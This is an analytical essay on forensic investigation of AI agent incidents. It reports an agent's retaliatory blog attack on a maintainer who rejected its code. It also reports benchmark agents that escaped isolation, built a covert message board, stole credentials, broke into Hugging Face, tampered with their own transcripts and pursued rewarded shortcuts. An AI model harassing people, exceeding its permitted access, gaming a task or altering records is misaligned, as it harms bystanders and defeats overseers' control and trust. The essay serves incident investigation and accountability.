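*DiagChain* (2026) tested how well six models could reconstruct the steps of an attack from evidence. Smaller models often found evidence but lost it before submitting their answer. Larger models more often failed to put the whole sequence in order. Letting the models interact more with the evidence didn't consistently help.

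*SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models a copy of the disk from a compromised machine, together with the security alerts. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but struggled with intrusions that had triggered no alert. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines.

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), of Amazon Web Services, report a more favourable result in *SIR-Bench*, where they tested their own agent on 794 cases. The agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, accepting the other 26.6% as real. A verdict of "real incident" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 97.1 divided by 26.6, or about 3.7. If one alert in ten is real, an alert that the agent calls real has only a 29% chance of being real.

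Missing data is a particular danger in a timeline. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) describes an AI system reconstructing a user's activity from partial copies of a phone's memory. The system filled the gaps with invented activity, and the result looked complete. A human investigator marked the gaps and left them empty. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not measure how often it happens.

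## Working out whether an agent, a person or both were acting

A timeline can show when an account posted something without showing who composed it. A person may have typed the text, an agent may have produced it with nobody watching, or a person may have told an agent what to write. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, used public records to try to work out which of these explained an attack on him. An account called crabby-rathbun had just published it under the name MJ Rathbun.

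### The pull request and the post

On 10 February, the account opened pull request 31132, which replaced a slow way of combining arrays of numbers with a faster one. Shambaugh had proposed the change in an issue meant for beginners, and matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The account's website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own machine, so he closed the pull request.

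The account responded with a blog post attacking him and linked to it from the closed pull request. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the affair, and the AI Incident Database keeps copies of them. The first, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the attack at length. The account called him prejudiced and insecure, and claimed that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The account later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

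News coverage then added false information to the public record. Shambaugh reported in his second post, *More Things Have Happened* (2026), that an Ars Technica article quoted sentences he had never written. The outlet admitted that AI had generated the quotes and retracted the article.

Some of the account's claims are easy to check. MJ Rathbun's second post about the dispute, *Two Hours of War* (2026), complains that matplotlib accepted a 25% speedup from Shambaugh but rejected "my 36% speedup". A copy of the pull request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* attributes the same measurement, a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, to benchmarks in the original issue. Shambaugh says he ran those benchmarks himself, so the account was criticizing him with his own result.

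The account's posts are also inconsistent. *Two Hours of War* names three changed files, while MJ Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), dated a day earlier, gives the number as four. The changed lines in the pull request would show the correct number. Both posts are timestamped exactly midnight, almost certainly because the website software filled in a default. GitHub's time for the push would be far better evidence.

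### Fifty-nine hours of activity

In his second post, Shambaugh asked for plots of the account's activity on GitHub. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to make them. Shambaugh then collected fuller data and published it for download with his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, on The Shamblog. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hostile post came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

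The three hypotheses are that a person typed everything, that an agent acted unsupervised, and that an agent did most of the work but its operator steered it at the decisive moment. Likelihood ratios measure how well the activity data distinguish between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the observed pattern of activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing if a person typed everything and a 3 in 10 chance under either of the other hypotheses. If all three start out equally probable, the chance that a person typed everything falls to about 0.2%, and the other two rise to 49.9% each.

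The last two are equal because steering an agent needn't leave any public trace. The operator could have sent one sentence through a private chat in the eighth hour and done nothing else, and the activity data would look the same. Shambaugh later drew the same distinction in an interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. He said the attack took up only an hour or two, so someone could have been steering for part of the time but clearly not for all of it.

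The low figure for a person assumes one person working alone. Several people could have taken shifts, or one person could have written a script to keep the account active. The operator could also have written the attack personally while the agent continued its other work under the same login. Shambaugh argues that the research and the two posts of about 1,000 words each appeared too quickly for anyone to have done them by hand. That is evidence against a person working unaided, but a person with a chatbot could have worked just as fast.

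Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day, which might have indicated when the operator slept, but he distrusted the result. Much of the activity was in response to other people, so he thought the plot reflected when American GitHub users were active more than when the bot was. A fairer plot would count only actions that the account started itself, such as new pull requests.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, took this approach with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw agents check the site on a schedule, at least four hours apart, but can reply at once when someone mentions them. Li therefore ignored comments and measured how evenly each account spaced its posts:

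coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.1, while three gaps of a few minutes followed by one of 12 hours give more than 1.5. Li counted values below 0.5 as a sign of an agent following its schedule and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.

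Li had no posts of known origin to test these labels against, and concedes that an operator could imitate the rhythm by scheduling prompts. The main check was an outage, after which operators had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li took to mean that agents under human direction returned first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular posting over the first three days to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did, which contradicts the first explanation. The length of the outage is also doubtful, because Li puts it at 44 hours but gives start and end times nearly 68 hours apart.

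Irregular timing is also common among accounts that are plainly automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active Moltbook agents and classed 99 as irregular, counting both posts and comments. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A person could not type that fast, but may well have started the script. In the MJ Rathbun case, the lack of any break long enough for sleep is therefore better evidence of an agent than the regular spacing.

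### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh quotes in his fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It scheduled most of its own work, including regular checks for mentions on GitHub, and blogged about what it did so that the operator could follow it. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

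The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh's post reproduces one line of the denial as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding lines make clear that a "not" was left out by mistake, but a careless reader could take the line as a confession.

| What the operator disclosed | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| They controlled the agent's blog | Yes, because they published a post there |
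| The agent worked on a schedule | Partly; this fits the activity data, but Shambaugh had already published the data |
| The text of the agent's personality file | Partly; the agent had posted nearly the same text, but on the same blog |
| They used several companies' models | No, although the companies might have records |
| They sent only short messages and didn't order the attack | No |

The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to be "an asshole". Comparing it with OpenClaw's public default file shows which lines are new, but not who added them, because both the operator and the agent could edit the file. Shambaugh thought the spelling mistakes pointed to a person and other lines to an AI, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. A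 dated history of the file, which Shambaugh had requested before the operator came forward, would have helped a great deal.

Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The activity data can't explain why he thought the first almost four times as likely as the second. He also noted that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll, and that nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. Against that, the operator stayed anonymous, waited six days, and may have invented the personality file. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, though Shambaugh suspected unconnected opportunists.

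His odds seem reasonable, but they rest mostly on guesses about how a troll or a careless experimenter would behave. For the 5%, he cited an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity, though he noted it might refer to people prompting agents. The estimate appears to be Li's, which is a share of accounts, not of activity, and is based on irregular timing.

The operator's own description also makes it hard to classify the agent as either unsupervised or steered. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". If the operator gave that answer after Shambaugh closed the pull request, they told the agent to reply to him without supervision, though they didn't order an attack.

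### Proving control of an account

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had worked out how someone could claim the agent without giving a name. The person would send him a private message containing a unique key, such as a long random string, and then post the same key from one of MJ Rathbun's accounts. The message has to come first, because anyone could copy a key that was already public. A match in that order is good evidence that the sender can make the account post.

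This test is weaker if the agent replies to strangers. An outsider could send Shambaugh a key and then leave a comment asking the agent to repeat it. This is plausible because a reader named Kim Bruning reported under the third post that people had made many attempts to plant instructions for the agent. An investigator can check for this by searching public comments for the key. It would be safer to ask for something that a stranger's comment is unlikely to achieve, such as stopping all of the agent's activity for an agreed hour.

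Shambaugh's description of the disclosure doesn't mention a key, but posting the operator's statement on the agent's blog required the same sort of access. Shambaugh also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account then stopped posting. Together, these facts make it very likely that whoever wrote the statement controlled the agent by then. They are weaker evidence of who controlled it on 11 February, because someone could have obtained the login after that date, and they don't identify the writer.

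### The agent's account of its own instructions

The agent had written about its orders before the operator's statement. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes in the third post, it said it had received guidance only after the matplotlib dispute, and that this guidance was to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". It also named its operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised readers not to rely on it.

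There are three reasons for this caution about the comment. According to SOUL.md, the agent would "wake up fresh" each session with files as its memory, and both the agent and the operator could change those files. The operator was also rotating models, so different models may have written the comment and the attack. Finally, the comment argued about whether the operator was to blame, so the agent had a reason to describe its instructions in a way that suited its case.

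The operator claims to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the negative feedback. That wording matches neither phrase in the agent's comment. Both accounts place the correction after the attack, and Shambaugh took this as evidence that the agent had acted unsupervised. But the agent's comment was already public when the operator wrote the statement, so the operator could have taken the order of events from it.

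An agent's account of its actions can be more useful than its account of its instructions, because an account of actions often includes details that an investigator can check. The blog post *Two Hours of War* lists the searches that the agent ran on Shambaugh's contributions, and those searches would have left no public event. It also mentions that the agent posted a comment with a broken link, deleted it and posted a corrected one. Without the blog post, an investigator might never have known to look for the deleted comment in an event archive.

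### Is the prompt necessary, and does the answer matter?

Daniel Feenberg wrote in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." He is right that public activity can't replace the prompt as evidence of what the operator asked for. But he was wrong to add that there was no evidence of the AI acting without supervision. The activity lasted 59 hours, and nobody supervises anything continuously for that long.

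The prompt might not settle the matter either. An operator can publish a harmless prompt and leave out a later message. Even with a complete set of messages, people could still disagree about whether a standing order such as "Don't stand down" amounts to an instruction to retaliate.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh said of the two possible explanations that "neither is good news". If someone ordered the attack, agents have made targeted harassment easy and very hard to trace. If nobody did, a piece of software attacked a person who stood in its way. This is a strong argument that the incident matters even if a human ordered it.

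But the answer still matters for blame and for prevention. An operator who orders an attack is responsible in a different way from one who writes an aggressive personality file and then doesn't pay attention. Tracing accounts to their owners would help deter deliberate attacks, while preventing those that result from inattention might require safer default settings or a rule that the agent asks before publishing anything about a named person.

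### Marks that agents leave on their work

MJ Rathbun was open about being an agent. Its website named OpenClaw, and Simon Willison noted on his weblog (2026) that its profile had a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, an OpenClaw theme. Coding agents more often declare themselves in a trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message. Robbes and colleagues describe agents that add a "Co-authored-by" trailer and others that add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Less commonly, an agent appears as the commit's main author. A link to a session log, like the one GitHub's cloud agent adds, is more useful than these labels.

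A trailer is ordinary text, so a person can add one to a commit that no agent touched. More often, the trailer is missing from an agent's work, because the user switched it off or the tool didn't add one by default. Defaults also change. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that the default for crediting Copilot in VS Code changed in three consecutive releases. To interpret a missing trailer, an investigator therefore needs to know which tool, version and settings the operator was using.

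Searching for only one kind of mark can miss most of an agent's commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in an October 2025 snapshot by searching for both its account and text in commit messages. The account search alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. An agent's apparent activity also depends on whether pull requests or commits are counted. OpenAI's Codex had the most pull requests of any agent but was almost absent from the commits, because few commits carried its mark.

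### Recognising an agent without its marks

Other researchers have tried to recognise agents from how they write. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as description length and commit message structure. Its F1 score, which combines how often the classifier's answers are right with how many cases it finds, was 97.2%. But the classifier only had to identify which of the five agents had submitted a pull request, which is much easier than telling whether an agent was involved at all.

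*AgenTag* (2026) goes further by removing the marks agents use to identify themselves, distinguishing agents from people, and allowing for agents the classifier has never seen. It found that agents differ less in their code than in how they describe it. A maintainer could therefore identify an agent from the title and description as soon as a pull request opens, but an operator could disguise the agent by rewriting a few paragraphs.

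Horikawa and colleagues ran a harder and more realistic test. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 projects, removed the marks of five agents, and tested their detectors on projects absent from the training data. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, meaning it would rank a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. Only 5.9% of the commits in the test came from agents, however, and at that share the best precision was 0.332, so about two in three flagged commits were labeled "human".

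Some of those labels may be wrong. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it had no recognised sign of AI and didn't come from a known bot, so unsigned agent work would count as human. In an earlier dataset, 5% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained explicit agent identifiers. The detector's true precision could therefore be somewhat higher.

If the figures are accurate, a flag multiplies the odds that an agent wrote a commit by roughly 8 (the likelihood ratio), from about 0.063 to about 0.5. If other evidence already made an agent as likely as not, a flag would raise the probability to about 89%. The probability would be much lower for a flagged commit chosen at random from a project's history.

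Even that ratio may not hold for another agent or another year. Most of the signal came from message length and the size of the change. In the typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, one method's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.524, barely better than chance. For Copilot, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried a standard template.

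Many changes also have more than one author. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code were revised further. Labeling the whole pull request "agent" wouldn't show who wrote each commit.

The same paper describes a dispute that neither marks nor style settled. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits carried an agent's mark. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the public evidence doesn't establish who was right.

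## What investigators with private logs could establish

Session logs would probably settle the argument over the media player's pull request, but only the contributor could supply them. Investigators did get private logs after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team from two outside research organisations each reconstructed the attack from different records, so readers can compare the results.

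### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits down to one person's mistake. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three classes:

- System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
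- Contextual factors depend on the job. They include the task, the available tools and the information the agent finds.
- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act properly. They come last in the chain, and system or contextual factors lead to them.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter for such instructions is a system factor. Separating them helps because the remedies differ. The developer can add a filter, and whoever runs the agent can block the page.

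Investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system (and preferably access to it) and details of its tools to test explanations like these. Very little of this is normally public. The most sensitive item is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

| Class of cause | Records most likely to reveal it | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|
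| System factors | Training records, system prompt, scaffolding code, access to the model | Prompts and code that the company chooses to publish; almost nothing about training |
| Contextual factors | The user's prompt, tool settings, browser history | Public issues and web pages, but not a list of what the agent read |
| Cognitive errors | Chain of thought and tool calls, in order | Actions that left a public trace, without the reasoning |

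Incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and companies rarely volunteer a chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

### Three reconstructions of one attack

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents could download software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran, and they found ways to use it both as a message board and as a route to the internet. They then took over a third party's code sandbox and from there broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

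Hugging Face published its reconstruction in late July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary at length. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox, which it then matched with logs from its own platform. It recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. This count is a minimum because it covers only the logs Hugging Face could retrieve. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the count is a better measure of effort than of damage.

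The other two reconstructions were published together on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report draws on the company's monitoring systems, its agents' transcripts and files the agents had stored elsewhere. The outside investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

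| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from the outside sandbox; its own platform logs | Monitoring alerts, transcripts, files the agents had stored | About 1,300 transcripts; 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main count | About 17,600 actions | Agents' code ran on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of them in the attack |
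| Most detailed on | The route through Hugging Face's systems | The months before the attack and the company's response | The agents' reasoning and cooperation |

The accounts agree closely on several important steps. For example, OpenAI dates the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's systems to 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the outside team relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

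Other times differ by hours. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's logs contain a command run with full administrative rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events lists the first command on what seems to be the same sandbox at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrative access at 11:34. If these entries describe the same step, the earlier time is the better one, because OpenAI may not have had the records that Hugging Face retrieved.

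The sources also differ on when agents first used the message board. OpenAI's table lists the first message between agents on the rebuilt server at 16:01 on 8 July, when an agent created a folder. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the main board used a folder to send a message at around 23:00, about seven hours after discovering that it could create folders. The 16:01 folder was therefore probably a test. A server log can show the second at which the folder was created, but investigators would need the transcript to learn why the agent created it.

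### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. This was reasonable, since the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to this benchmark or a similar one. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers.

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

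Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could calculate the answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

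OpenAI wasn't running such a check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated, so a false belief led to much of the attack.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the false belief was a cognitive error, and the impossible tasks and shared server were contextual factors. There were also system factors, because OpenAI's later review of training found that the research model behind most of the attack had been rewarded for similar shortcuts. Investigators needed private records to establish each of these: the chain of thought for the cognitive error, the test configuration for the contextual factors and the training history for the system factors. Hugging Face had none of these records.

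Action logs contain some evidence about intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents had set every destructive cloud command to simulate its effect without carrying it out. That suggests caution, but OpenAI's report describes the agents altering a private code repository and opening a draft pull request there, which someone closed without merging.

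The transcripts also show that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped by about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, and without the transcripts a reader might credit the defenders for that drop. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's table has no entry for it.

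### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated parts of the same incident for several days without knowing it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems during an ExploitGym run. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

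The matching credentials weren't conclusive by themselves, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet and two unrelated attackers could have found the same ones. The storage account and the server address are much harder to explain as a coincidence. The address alone would have left Hugging Face unsure whether OpenAI's agents were the attackers or an intruder was using OpenAI's server. OpenAI's records of its own agents made an intruder very unlikely.

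OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, responders found that agents had gained administrative control of the server. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Nobody had yet put these private records together. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realized the message board was significant.

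### How complete were the transcripts?

OpenAI gave the outside team about 80 transcripts, and soon afterwards about 200 more. It chose them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. A selection like this is useful for studying known events, but it can leave out whatever the searcher didn't think to look for.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant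 activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them. For six more they found the agent but not the action, mostly because part of the agent's transcript was missing, and one message remained unexplained.

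The investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample supports this only roughly, since a result of 93 out of 100 messages is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

The larger set also showed that the team had made mistakes by reading only a small part of the record. They had taken "PHASEONE" in agents' messages for a stage of some joint project, but it was the name of an agent, and usually referred to one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

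This test would miss any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main message board, because both the transcripts and the sampled messages came from searches based on that board. Wijk and colleagues found some communication elsewhere but judged it a small minority. Hugging Face and OpenAI would have to cooperate on a stronger test, which would take a random sample of the attackers' actions from Hugging Face's logs and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

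Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI saved a copy on 20 July, because they had regained administrative access to the server the day before. The transcripts up to 13 July contain failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, so Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board materially, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had altered parts of over 7% of them. OpenAI reported, however, that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. Both can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the outside team received, but neither document makes clear whether they do. Signed logs are one possible remedy for tampering.

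### Dating actions that had no timestamps

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

They began with moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example because it asked its computer for the date or received a dated reply from a website. They then spread the entries between two such moments evenly:

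estimated time = earlier clock time + (entries since then ÷ entries between the two clock times) × time between them

Suppose an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again, 40 entries later, at 10:20. The method dates the tenth entry to 10:05. But if the agent spent 15 of those minutes waiting for its second command to finish, the tenth entry came after 10:15, and the estimate is more than ten minutes early.

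To test the method, the team hid known clock times, estimated each one from its neighbours and compared the estimates with the known times. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

These figures make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Clock sightings come in clusters, so in most trials the neighbouring times were close. Errors are probably larger in long stretches without a clock and near the ends of transcripts, where the team had to extrapolate. OpenAI also retrieved the true times of 20 actions. The clock sightings among them were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes.

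The estimated times are accurate enough to establish that the rush to attack Hugging Face followed the breakthroughs of 11 July, but not to decide which of two agents had an idea first if their times are two minutes apart.

### Letting AI read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could read only a tiny part. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 in computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

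Some of the AI analysts' work was wrong. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request in Hugging Face's private repository, with a harmless-looking commit message, and the analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst had overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the pull request.

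GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The risk depends on the finding. When an AI analyst traces a message to an agent, it cites a particular line in a transcript, which a person can check in a minute. Its summary of why hundreds of agents joined an attack is much harder to check, because a person would need to read the surrounding reasoning to know whether the chosen quotations were typical. Having another company's model repeat some of the work would reduce the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have to let that model read its transcripts.

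Hugging Face also relied on AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. The outside team ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. An investigator with complete logs but no suitable model could be unable to analyse them in time.

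### What OpenAI controlled

The outside team got its evidence from OpenAI and worked on the company's premises for six days in total. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The private version contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers cannot check this claim, but it is more credible than the same assurance from OpenAI would be, because Wijk and colleagues had seen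 the deleted passages and accepted no payment apart from the computing credit.

They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

Because the investigators worked on the premises, they couldn't look anything up after they left. They had lost track of which agent wrote one passage they quote. In another case, an agent seemed to agree to a risky experiment, but they couldn't confirm that it had gone ahead. They also couldn't question the research model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, by contrast, researchers could rerun the model.

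OpenAI also improved the investigation a good deal. It invited the team back twice, and its own larger test confirmed that its first selection of transcripts was inadequate. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

### Corrections to the public statements

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. In it, the company said it was still assessing the damage. Later statements filled in or changed several points.

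| Subject | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model responsible | 16 July, Hugging Face: unknown | 21 July, OpenAI: its own models |
| Internal material taken | 16 July, Hugging Face: a limited set of datasets and several credentials | 26 August, OpenAI: also four private code repositories |
| OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face | Early August, OpenAI's conference talk: 16 July | 26 August, OpenAI: 17 July |

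The date in the last row comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises the talk, so the mistake may be in the summary rather than the talk. The one-day difference matters little here because both dates fall before OpenAI realised its own agents were involved.

Dubach reports that Hugging Face also corrected its description of how long the attack lasted, to distinguish the whole campaign (about four and a half days) from the time inside Hugging Face's systems (about two and a half). The published times support the correction. The first and last recovered actions are 4 days, 11 hours and 46 minutes apart. OpenAI's table lists the first disclosure of internal data by a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 on 11 July, which is 2 days, 9 hours and 36 minutes before the last action. An investigator who used the longer figure for the time inside Hugging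 Face's systems would search two extra days of its logs, and might blame safeguards that the agents hadn't yet reached.

Hugging Face wrote in its timeline that the agents had accessed five datasets of customer content. The statement doesn't need correcting, but readers could easily take it for the full extent of the intrusion, and it doesn't cover the company's own code and credentials.

### What outsiders could have found

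Some of the attack was public, because the agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face under ordinary user accounts. The companies later removed much of this material, but a public archive had been automatically copying the descriptions of new datasets, including the parts that contained the agents' code.

In *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack*, Kane describes asking OpenAI's Codex to search for anything still online. After about a day, Codex had found several of the agents' uploads in this archive, with the account names. One had an upload time of 11:30:52 UTC on 11 July, and another contained the address of OpenAI's package server.

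An outsider could in principle have connected the attack with OpenAI before either company did, but it would have been difficult. Kane recognised the files because their names and methods matched timelines that were published only after OpenAI had come forward. The address alone would have been a strong reason to call OpenAI, but it wouldn't have proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and someone could have planted it to mislead people.

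A follow-up post, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, found changes to a public dataset under an official Hugging Face account. According to the post, agents probably made these changes with a stolen staff credential. Someone who relied on the account name would have blamed Hugging Face employees. The search also turned up exposed keys, which Hugging Face then helped remove.

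The same post shows how hard it is to infer motives from public files. The agents had given their attack scripts obvious names, which a real attacker would be unlikely to do, so the post suggested that they might have thought they were in a hacking exercise. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, which weakens this as an excuse. The post also identified two groups of accounts and suggested that they might belong to two agents or to two phases of one attack, but the transcripts contained about 700 participants.

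Kane reported no similar view into OpenAI's package server or Hugging Face's internal systems, so the public files couldn't show the message board, the false belief about the scorer or the warnings OpenAI received in June. The evidence Kane did find also became harder to check, because the archive was offline by 9 August. Anyone who wants to repeat the search now needs a copy saved before then.

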